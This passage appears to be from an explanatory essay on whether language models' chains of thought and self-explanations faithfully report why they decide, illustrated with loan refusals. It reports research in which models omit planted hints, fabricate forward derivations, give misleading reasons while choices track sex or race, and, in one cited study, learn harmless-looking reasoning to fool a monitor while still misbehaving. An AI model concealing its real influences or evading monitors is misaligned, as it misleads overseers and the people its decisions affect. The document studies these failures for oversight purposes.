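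Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested this by transferring reasoning between models on 100 problems that require calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. They took one model's chain of thought, had a separate model delete any statement of the final answer, and gave the rest to other models as if it were their own. Sharing reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. One model got 45% of the problems right with no reasoning, but only 24% with a chain of thought from a much smaller model. This is good evidence that written reasoning can lead a model to a right or a wrong answer.

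Even so, the reasoning may not have steered the answer in any particular case. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. The paper tests for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking the model to answer immediately. If the model already answers "refuse" after the first of six sentences, the other five probably only justify a conclusion it had already reached. They may still be accurate, just as a loan officer may decide at a glance and give the true reason afterwards.

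Barez and colleagues note that models probably depend more on written reasoning in hard tasks, where they can't reach the answer without intermediate steps. This is less reassuring for lending than for mathematics, because a language model can produce "refuse" directly from the loan file. A lender therefore can't assume that the model needed the reasoning it wrote.

Written reasoning can influence an answer without naming everything else that influenced it. Suppose an applicant's postcode leads the model to write that the applicant's circumstances look unstable, and this sentence leads it to refuse the application. Deleting the sentence will lower the probability of refusal, so the reasoning passes a test of influence, but an applicant who reads it will not learn that the postcode mattered. Much of the disagreement about chains of thought is between researchers who test for influence and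 researchers who test for completeness.

### Planting a hint

To test for completeness, a researcher has to know something that influenced the answer, and usually adds that influence deliberately. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switched to C, the hint had very probably changed its answer. Young kept only those cases and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

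Barez and colleagues recount two earlier studies in which models' written reasoning often left out what had influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two newer reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

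Young's figures are higher. Twelve models with downloadable weights changed their answers to match a written hint in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size made little difference.

Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found for the same model, so the higher rates do not necessarily mean that models have improved. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the developer may have updated the model, and that the new definition of acknowledgement was broader. The results also depend heavily on the scoring. Young had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge every case, and also used a combination of keyword searches and three other language models. The second method gave 82.6% and the first gave 69.7%. For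 hints about a professor's opinion, the figures were 97.3% and 53.9%. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first by one method and seventh by the other. Nobody labelled a sample by hand to check which method was right, so a percentage from this test means little without a description of the hints and the judge.

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues used less explicit hints, such as a user's remark that they like one of the options. Two small recent models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, scored 22.5% and 12.0% for acknowledging them. When the researchers told the models to ignore the user's opinion, acknowledgement fell to 1.9% and zero among the answers that still followed the hint. A lender that tells its model to disregard postcodes might likewise find that the model mentions them less often in the decisions they still affect.

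How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's experiment, as classified by Claude Sonnet 4, the models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. A note in a loan file recording that the bank refused the applicant last year looks more like the second kind.

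Reasoning models typically write their chain of thought separately from the final answer, and many products show users only the answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. The gap may be partly due to short answers leaving little room for anything else. Either way, a lender who passes on only the final answer will usually leave out the evidence that an officer or applicant would want most.

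### Working backwards from 4

The hint test can show that written reasoning leaves something out, but not what the model did instead. Lindsey and colleagues used their tracing method to examine what the model did in one case. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including a cosine of 0.8, and arrived at 4. According to the tracing, it had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5, and had then written the steps as if it had calculated forwards.

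This is stronger evidence than an omission because the researchers could trace the suggestion to the step it produced. The 0.8 may also have helped produce the final 4, so the text could have influenced the answer while misstating where its numbers came from. This is only one case, and nobody knows how often models do the same with loan files. For example, a remark that the branch expects to refuse a loan could lead a model to pick the strictest reading of the lending policy.

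### Failures without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They gave models 4,834 pairs of questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared, so one answer in each pair has to be yes. One pair asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both of these questions. For the first, it reasoned correctly that the river is in India, the salt flat is in Argentina, and India is further north. For the second, it dropped this argument and wrote that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. Each argument could seem acceptable on its own, but the two together suggest that the model leaned towards answering no, and this leaning appears in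 neither argument.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far worse on one version than the other and leaned the same way across similar questions. By this standard, rates ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

The same model acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in Chen and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because the 25% is a share of answers that a hint had changed, while the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, and most factual questions contain nothing that would push a model towards a wrong answer. CVs and loan files contain much that might, such as the names that biased models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test.

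In some of the contradictory pairs, the reasoning may still accurately show how the model reached its answers, because the order of a question could affect which facts the model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues could rule this out most clearly for a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, in which the model gave the same facts both times but switched its argument.

The evidence for another failure, silent error correction, is weaker than some accounts suggest. A model might write that a triangle's longest side is 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have used something it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues credit Arcuschin and colleagues with documenting such cases, but Arcuschin and colleagues report this part of their work as a negative result. Across five models, they flagged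 between 0% and about 2% of each model's correct answers to mathematics and science problems, and thought the models had probably memorised those answers. In one flagged answer, GPT-4o wrote *y* = 2 × *y* for the number of bananas in a basket, then used *y* = 2 × 70 and reached the right total. The first equation could easily be a slip in notation.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) inserted errors into models' reasoning text and found that the models sometimes still reached the correct answer. The models recovered more often when the error was obvious or the context contained more evidence for the right answer. These conditions affected corrections stated in the text differently from silent ones, which suggests that different mechanisms produce them.

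A loan officer cannot infer from a model's correct answer that the steps before it were sound. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether each step of a model's reasoning is faithful to a text it was given. Of the reasoning chains with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. Sometimes the model had ignored the text and used facts from its training that happened to fit. "Faithful" here refers to the source text, so the figure does not measure how well the reasoning reflects the model's own process.

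### The case for incomplete reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper and to the hint test in general. They argue that a model's computation runs along many paths at once and that any readable text has to compress it, so reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest. They ran the hint test on three small models, which failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time, and then examined those failures in other ways.

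One check replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was contributing to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of the failures in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Another check trained the model to forget a single reasoning step, then had it answer again without written reasoning. For one of the models, forgetting a step changed the answer in at least half of the testable cases.

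They also sampled each answer many times to see whether any version mentioned the hint. If c of n samples mention it, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen samples does is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With hints from a professor, this probability came close to 0.9 for one model at k = 16, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two. With hints in the form of metadata or black squares next to the suggested option, it hardly rose.

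Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign that the reasoning was merely incomplete, but the formula produces a steep rise from a low starting point. If 16 of 128 samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one drawn sample mentions it is 0.125 for one sample and about 0.90 for sixteen. The refused applicant gets one decision and one chain of thought, so the relevant figure for them is 0.125.

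Their best experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Suppose the planted hint is a manager's remark in a loan file. With the original file and its original reasoning, the model refuses the loan with a probability of 60%. If someone adds the remark but keeps the original reasoning, the probability rises to 65%. If someone instead keeps the original file but pastes in the reasoning the model wrote with the remark present, the probability rises to 80%. In this invented case, the direct effect is 5 points and the indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 20 points.

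With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. Results were similar for a larger model, and for a reasoning model on one of two sets of questions. So a chain of thought that omits a hint often still influences the answer.

This disproves the claim that such reasoning is always an afterthought, but the applicant who reads it still learns nothing about the manager. An indirect effect means only that the remark changed the reasoning and the reasoning changed the verdict. The false derivation in the trigonometry case could pass the same test. The scoring was also unreliable. When the language model that judged the responses reported a mention of the hint, it was right only 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated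 the first two checks on responses that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results. The scoring problem still affects the repeated sampling, which relies on counting mentions.

They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they call the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. That measure is the one that matters to someone who suspects discrimination.

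A more general defence is that people's accounts of their decisions are also incomplete. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical settings other people can question a person's account and check it against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Researchers may also inspect a model's activations, but nobody has the right to inspect a human decision-maker's brain.

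### How far researchers rely on it

Barez and colleagues studied how much research depends on chains of thought being faithful. They collected 1,000 research papers from between April 2024 and June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and had GPT-4o sort excerpts from each paper into five levels. Papers at the lowest level make no claim about interpretability. Papers at the second level use the word only as framing, and those at the third show the reasoning to people as an explanation. At the top two levels, the paper's method or its case for safety depends on the reasoning being a true account. The instructions asked GPT-4o to imagine proof that chains of thought do not reflect a model's computation, and to list which of the paper's claims would then be false.

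GPT-4o put 217 papers, or 21.7%, in the top two levels. The share was 14 of 35 in medicine (40%), 14 of 37 for autonomous robots (38%) and 3 of 13 in law and finance (23%). These samples are small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 56% in medicine and from about 8% to 50% in law and finance. The rate in medicine is probably above the overall 21.7%, but the law and finance sample is too small to tell whether its rate is.

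The overall figure may be too high. In one of the researchers' checks, a human annotator classified 100 papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Their labels were within one level of each other for 80% of the papers. But GPT-4o put ten papers in the top levels that the annotator did not, mostly because these papers used chains of thought in their method without claiming that they explain anything. If the sample was typical, about 100 of the 217 papers are doubtful, although GPT-4o may have missed others. A cautious reading is that roughly a tenth to a fifth of all the papers surveyed rest a central claim on an assumption that the hint tests contradict. The survey covers only research papers, so it does not show how many hospitals or lenders rely on the same assumption.

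### Making the reasoning more complete

Developers can train models to mention more of what influences them. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method by Turpin and colleagues (2025) that cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava doubt that this carries over to new situations, because the tests closely resembled the training data. Training can also do harm. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it kept misbehaving. Similarly, if a lender penalised a model for every mention of a postcode, the model might stop mentioning postcodes but still use them in its decisions.

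Luo and colleagues change the decision to fit the explanation. After a model gives an answer and an explanation, a second language model lists the facts in the input and deletes those that the explanation doesn't give as reasons. The first model then answers again from the shortened input, without access to its earlier response, so the deleted facts can no longer affect its answer. In the example of the two nurses, the method would delete the candidates' sex, since GPT-3.5's explanations never gave it as a reason.

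The researchers tested the method by comparing each fact's effect on the answer with how often the explanation credited it. In questions with planted hints, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. In questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, the gains were smaller and within the margin of error. The smallest model credited different facts each time it ran, so the method kept deleting different ones and did not reduce the number of hidden influences. The method also does not correct explanations that credit a fact that had no effect.

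In the loan case, the method would delete the postcode because it doesn't appear in the model's three reasons. It would delete the hospital stay for the same reason, leaving the two late payments without the circumstances that excuse them. Luo and colleagues designed the method on the assumption that hidden influences are often facts that should not count, such as a candidate's sex. A lender who used it would first have to specify which facts the model must always receive, and that requires a view about which facts should count in a fair decision.

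## What a model can report about its own decisions

A loan officer who doubts a refusal can ask the model, "Why did you refuse this application?" The reply is a self-explanation, the account a model gives, when asked, of why it produced an answer. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, but this reply comes after the refusal and could not have affected it. Suppose the model replies that it refused mainly because of the applicant's two late payments. The officer can rely on this only if the reply reflects what happened when the model produced the word "refuse".

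### The argument that no such report is possible

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's explanation of its own decision can't reflect how it made that decision. When asked for reasons, the model runs again and predicts one token after another, as it would for a recipe. A real explanation would draw on the activations, weights or training data behind the decision. Sarkar says the model has no access to these when it writes the reply, so the reply cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". Asking for the decision and the reasons in a single prompt may change the decision, but the reasons still have no connection to the mechanism that produced it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they seem to explain.

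To illustrate the harm, Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was and that it appeared in legal databases. This is good evidence that people believe confident replies. But we can learn little from it about whether models can report their reasons, because the lawyer asked whether a case existed, not why ChatGPT had produced it.

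Whether a text reports something depends on the information that went into it. Sarkar is right that the model writes its reply by the same process as any other text, but that process can produce reliable answers. When someone asks for the capital of France, it produces "Paris", which is reliable because training stored that fact in the weights.

The argument therefore rests on the claim that no record of the earlier computation is available, which is wrong as a general claim about language models. The file and the verdict are usually still in the prompt when the officer asks, so the model can reread them. An outsider could do that too, and would probably guess that the late payments mattered. But unlike the outsider, the model also draws on activations from earlier tokens, including those that led to "refuse", through its attention layers as it generates each new token. The software either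 keeps these activations in memory or recomputes them from the same text. Traces of the earlier computation can therefore affect the reply, though they won't necessarily make it accurate.

The random draw that picked "refuse" over "approve" leaves no trace except the word itself. If the officer pastes only the verdict and the covering letter into a new chat, or asks a different model, the model that answers has no access to the original traces.

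*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) presents evidence that some of Anthropic's models use such traces. When Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and asked about it, the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared, and the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations. This contradicts the claim that a model cannot consult its earlier states, although remembering a planned word is much simpler than remembering why a loan application failed.

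Herrewijnen and colleagues accept Sarkar's argument and add that self-explanations can vary from one run to the next, which is a practical problem. An officer who asks five times might get an answer citing late payments three times and debts twice. Both may have contributed to the refusal, but someone who asks only once won't see that the model's explanation changes.

### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains a well-known example of a wrong self-explanation. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. They traced the answer through the model's features and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out the last digit using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The model combined an estimate of roughly 92 with a last digit of 5 to get 95.

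When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one, and added the tens.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying the one. It had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance, and training produced a different method. Nothing in that process would have made the explanation match the method.

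Barez and colleagues classify the reply as incomplete because it omits the shortcuts. That seems generous, since the reply also describes a carrying step that did not appear in the tracing. The tracing captures only part of what a model does, so it could have missed some carrying, but the routes it found were enough to account for the answer.

The same could easily happen with loans. People who write about refusals mention debts and late payments, so a model that imitates them will too, whatever led it to refuse a loan. Unlike with addition, the model may well refuse for those reasons, because it learned about lending from the same writing. One example can't show how often a model explains itself correctly, and tracing thousands of decisions by hand isn't practical.

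### Using an explanation to predict the next decision

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested self-explanations on a large scale without looking inside the models. They avoided the hint test because newer models increasingly ignore planted hints. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if the model refused an applicant because of late payments, it should be more likely to approve a similar applicant who always paid on time.

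The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets. Three were medical, on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. Three others were about whether an employee would soon leave, whether a person earned over $50,000, and whether a bank customer would open a savings product. The seventh had dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail.

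Each model answered a question and explained its answer, sometimes before giving it and sometimes after. The researchers then chose a similar case. For the six datasets of people's records, this was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of the seven datasets. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, acted as observers. Each observer saw the first case and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

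The measure is called normalised simulatability gain. It is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30, meaning the explanation removed 30% of their errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

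Explanations improved observers' accuracy for every model. The gain, measured as a share of the possible improvement, ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to about 37% for a small Gemma model. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of about 35%. Gains increased with model size within the Qwen family but not among the commercial models, and the gain for Claude Opus 4.5 was only 28%. For the Qwen models, where the researchers could compare the two, explanations written for the user helped observers more than the chain of thought, which was more than five times as long.

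The gain varied widely by subject. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the driving dilemmas. One Gemma model had a gain of −30% on the dilemmas, so observers would have done better to ignore its explanations. A lender can't assume that a result from medical records will hold for its own loan files.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model whose answers vary randomly can't be predicted perfectly. The researchers estimated this effect by running two models many times. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. The explanations achieved only 35% or so, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

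### When the explanation points the wrong way

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models whose rates they list, and about 7% for the leading ones. The term is a little too strong, because the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation, and some in which the model may have changed its answer by chance.

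One of the clearest cases is a driving dilemma in which a car could either continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups had the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is "generally preferred over swerving" into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

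Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after citing a principle against "taking active measures" to cause harm. In both versions, both models chose the option that killed the men, which suggests that their choices depended on sex rather than on the stated principle. The researchers ran each version only once per model, so chance could have affected the results, but a principle about swerving doesn't easily explain the reversal.

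In an example closer to lending, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and gave her job as an executive as the main reason. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education earned $50,000 or less. Its explanation for the first prediction had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both differed between the two women, the example can't show which of them affected the prediction.

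In the income questions, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. Misleading explanations were a bigger problem when education changed. The study therefore did not find that models generally hide the influence of race. This is mildly reassuring, but it could also mean that race seldom affected the answers in this dataset. It doesn't show that a model would report the influence of race when race did affect its answer.

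### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

An explanation might help observers just because it is a sensible account of the case, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. If a model has privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack, its own explanation should help observers more than the replacement. They included only the top three models from each family, except for Gemini, which had two.

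| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Share of the gain that the other explanation achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than another model's, even when that model was stronger, but the advantage was small. Explanations from a model with no information about how the first one worked provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

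One pair of cases shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in an entry-level job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low salary for someone of her age and education. The researchers then showed both models a similar employee with more education and more years at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its answer, but Sonnet did not. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly when they used that model's own explanation and wrongly when they used the other model's.

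The researchers take the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but a model could have this advantage without any access to the particular computation behind its decision. The substitute explanations were the other models' reasons for their own answers, not attempts to explain the model under test. GPT-5.2 may generally treat length of service as important, both when it predicts who will leave and when it writes about the subject. Its explanation would then fit its decisions better than Sonnet's explanation would. A harder test would compare a model's explanation with that of an outsider who had studied hundreds of its decisions.

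### What a successful prediction proves

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing its cause. Someone who believed that Haiku adds by carrying the one, as taught in school, would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, because that method gives the same result as the one Haiku actually uses.

The same can happen with loans. Suppose a model refuses applicants because of their postcode but gives late payments as the reason, and late payments are more common in the postcodes it refuses. An observer who trusts the explanation will often predict other decisions correctly, because applicants without late payments tend to live in other postcodes. Mayne and colleagues' test makes this less likely by limiting changes to two features, but those two could be the postcode and the late payments. Only a file in which the postcode alone changes would show that the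 stated reason is false.

Part of the measured gain may also have little to do with the reasons given in the explanations. When a model's answer stayed the same from one case to the next, observers who hadn't seen the explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. Those who had seen it did so 12% to 20% of the time. The researchers treat this as a benefit because the explanations corrected a bias, but any text that made the first answer sound firm might have had some of the same effect.

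An officer who wants to know whether the model would approve the same applicant with lower debts needs only a correct prediction. But an applicant who suspects discrimination learns more from a failed prediction than from a successful one. If the model's decisions repeatedly contradict its stated rule in matched cases, the rule can't be a full account of those decisions, however well it predicts the rest.

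### Planting something for the model to report

Researchers can test self-reports more directly if they already know what a model should report. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) did this by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, like "Macbeth" choosing between flats. Each choice depended on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, with random weights from −100 to +100. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 examples of the characters' choices but never showed them the weights.

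The researchers then asked the models, in separate sessions, how heavily they weighed each attribute, and compared the replies with the weights that the models' choices implied. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which lacked the new preferences, it was 0.10 and about zero, so common sense could not explain the result.

Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. It also raised the correlation for preferences that the researchers had not planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These results are encouraging for lenders because the weights resemble those in a credit-scoring formula. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation in the weights unaccounted for. The models also reported general preferences, which may not explain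 a particular loan refusal.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, or consulted their own internal states. Training a model to value high ceilings may also have taught it to describe itself as valuing them, in which case it could give that description without introspecting.

Lindsey's main experiment comes closer to testing introspection. To find the activation pattern for a word, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about that word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought" into its activations, inserted the pattern, and asked whether the model noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before it mentioned the word, so that it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output, and then named the right concept.

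Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an inserted thought, it never reported one. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning inserted thoughts, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed one. Even the successful replies described how the thought felt, which nobody could check. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reports that models can detect concepts that researchers inserted earlier.

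These results show that a model's internal states can sometimes affect what it reports about them. They also suggest how much weight to give a self-explanation. If postcodes influenced 30 of 100 refusals, and the model reported this influence as reliably as Opus 4.1 reported inserted thoughts, it would mention the postcode in 6 cases. The officer should take those 6 reports very seriously. But 24 of the other 94 refusals would also have depended on the postcode, so when the model doesn't mention it, the officer should lower the estimated chance that it mattered only from 30% to about 26%. Real influences may be easier or harder to report than inserted ones, because inserted thoughts don't occur in ordinary use.

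### Training models to explain themselves

Several groups have tried to train models to report on their own decisions, with conflicting results on whether the models have privileged access to their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) taught models to predict, for example, how their output would change if someone altered their activations or removed part of the input. Models trained to explain themselves did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

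*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage in self-prediction. It trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict their own behaviour when a prompt changes, and both improved substantially on new cases. But each model, when trained on the other's behaviour instead, predicted it just as well as the other model did, so the training had taught facts about a model's habits that another model could learn equally well.

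The two results may be compatible, because one concerns mainly internal computations and the other only behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that an advantage in explaining internal states is expected, because a model by design already works with its own activations, while another model first has to learn to interpret them. On this view, the advantage is real but isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, mentions another negative result, that models were no better at predicting their own temperature setting than that of other models. Their apparent self-knowledge may therefore be general knowledge about language models.

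If training makes a model's explanations more accurate, they are more useful to a lender whether or not they count as introspection. If a separate model can explain the lender's model equally well, the lender could use it instead and avoid relying on the first model's account of its own decisions. But nobody has shown that training either model to give explanations produces reliable reasons for individual decisions on long files with covering letters.

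### People also invent reasons

Psychologists have long known that people can be wrong about why they did something. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said no. Psychologists call such sincere but invented accounts confabulation.

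In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Claude Opus 4.1 did better with the planted word "bread", although a stray word is easier to spot than a swap between two similar faces.

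Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their own behaviour using shared ideas about what usually causes it. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who only heard about an experiment tended to guess the same reasons participants gave. Haiku's account of carrying the one fits this pattern, as does the finding that a model's own explanation is only slightly more useful than another model's.

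People can sometimes describe their own decisions accurately, however. Plunkett and colleagues report that the highest correlation found between people's stated and actual weights for the factors in a decision is about 0.80, close to the 0.75 for their trained models. Other studies found people much less accurate.

People sometimes invent explanations for their decisions, but it is still reasonable to ask a loan officer for reasons. Likewise, the fact that some of a model's self-explanations are invented does not justify dismissing them all. But a lender should not treat a model's explanation as proof of why it refused an application. Loan officers' explanations should be checked too, for instance by comparing their decisions on similar applicants. A false explanation can do more damage when one model handles every application, because the same hidden influence may affect thousands of people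 and be concealed by the same respectable reason each time.

The lender can also check the model's explanation by rerunning the application without the late payments. This check wouldn't work on an officer, who would probably remember the application, but the model has no memory of earlier runs. If the refusal rate barely changes, the officer should stop relying on the model's explanation and look for another cause.

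## What it takes for a user to understand a decision

An explanation can be accurate without helping the user understand the decision. A full printout of a model's calculations would be perfectly faithful, but useless to a loan officer with thirty files to review in a morning. Understanding is something a person has or lacks, so testing whether an explanation has produced it means looking at what the person can do afterwards.

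### Four tests

Someone who understands a model's decision should be able to predict what the model will do in similar cases, notice when the model is wrong, say what would have changed the outcome, and judge whether the reasons for the decision are good. A lender could test its loan officers on all four abilities.

| Ability | What the officer does | How the lender checks |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Guesses the verdicts on 50 new files | Runs the model on the files |
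| Notice errors | Picks out the wrong verdicts in a mixed batch | Plants some verdicts that rest on a misread income |
| Say what would change the outcome | Names a change that would turn a refusal into an approval | Makes the change and reruns the file many times |
| Judge the reasons | Decides whether each reason justifies a refusal | Compares the answers with its lending policy and the views of experienced lenders |

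A user may pass one test of understanding, such as predicting a decision, and fail another, such as noticing a mistake. Suppose the model refuses nearly everyone with two recent late payments, whatever caused them. An officer who has spotted this pattern will correctly predict a refusal for the applicant who was in hospital. But if the officer assumes that the model used the covering letter, they won't notice that the refusal may be a mistake.

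By contrast, a colleague with twenty years in lending but no experience of the model might wrongly predict an approval, because illness explains the late payments. Once they saw the reason for the refusal, they would recognise it as a poor one. The applicant may have a third kind of knowledge. If the lender tells them that they would have been approved with £3,500 less debt, they know what would have changed their own outcome, but not how the model would treat another applicant or whether the debt limit is sensible.

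Mayne and colleagues tested only the ability to predict, but the ability to notice errors matters more to a loan officer whose job is to catch bad refusals.

### Simplified accounts that are true enough

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) also defines understanding partly by what people can do. On this account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and they can use that information. A causal pattern is a regular way that changing one thing changes another. Understanding comes in degrees, so a student who learns Newton's mechanics gains some real understanding of why objects fall, even though general relativity is more accurate.

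Fleisher uses this account to answer Babic and colleagues' objection to approximations such as LIME. Fleisher accepts that these approximations are imperfect and work differently from the black box, but points out that scientists use such models all the time. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and the amount of gas. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted each other. No such gas exists, but the law is roughly right in a wide range of conditions and is easier to use than the more accurate van der Waals equation.

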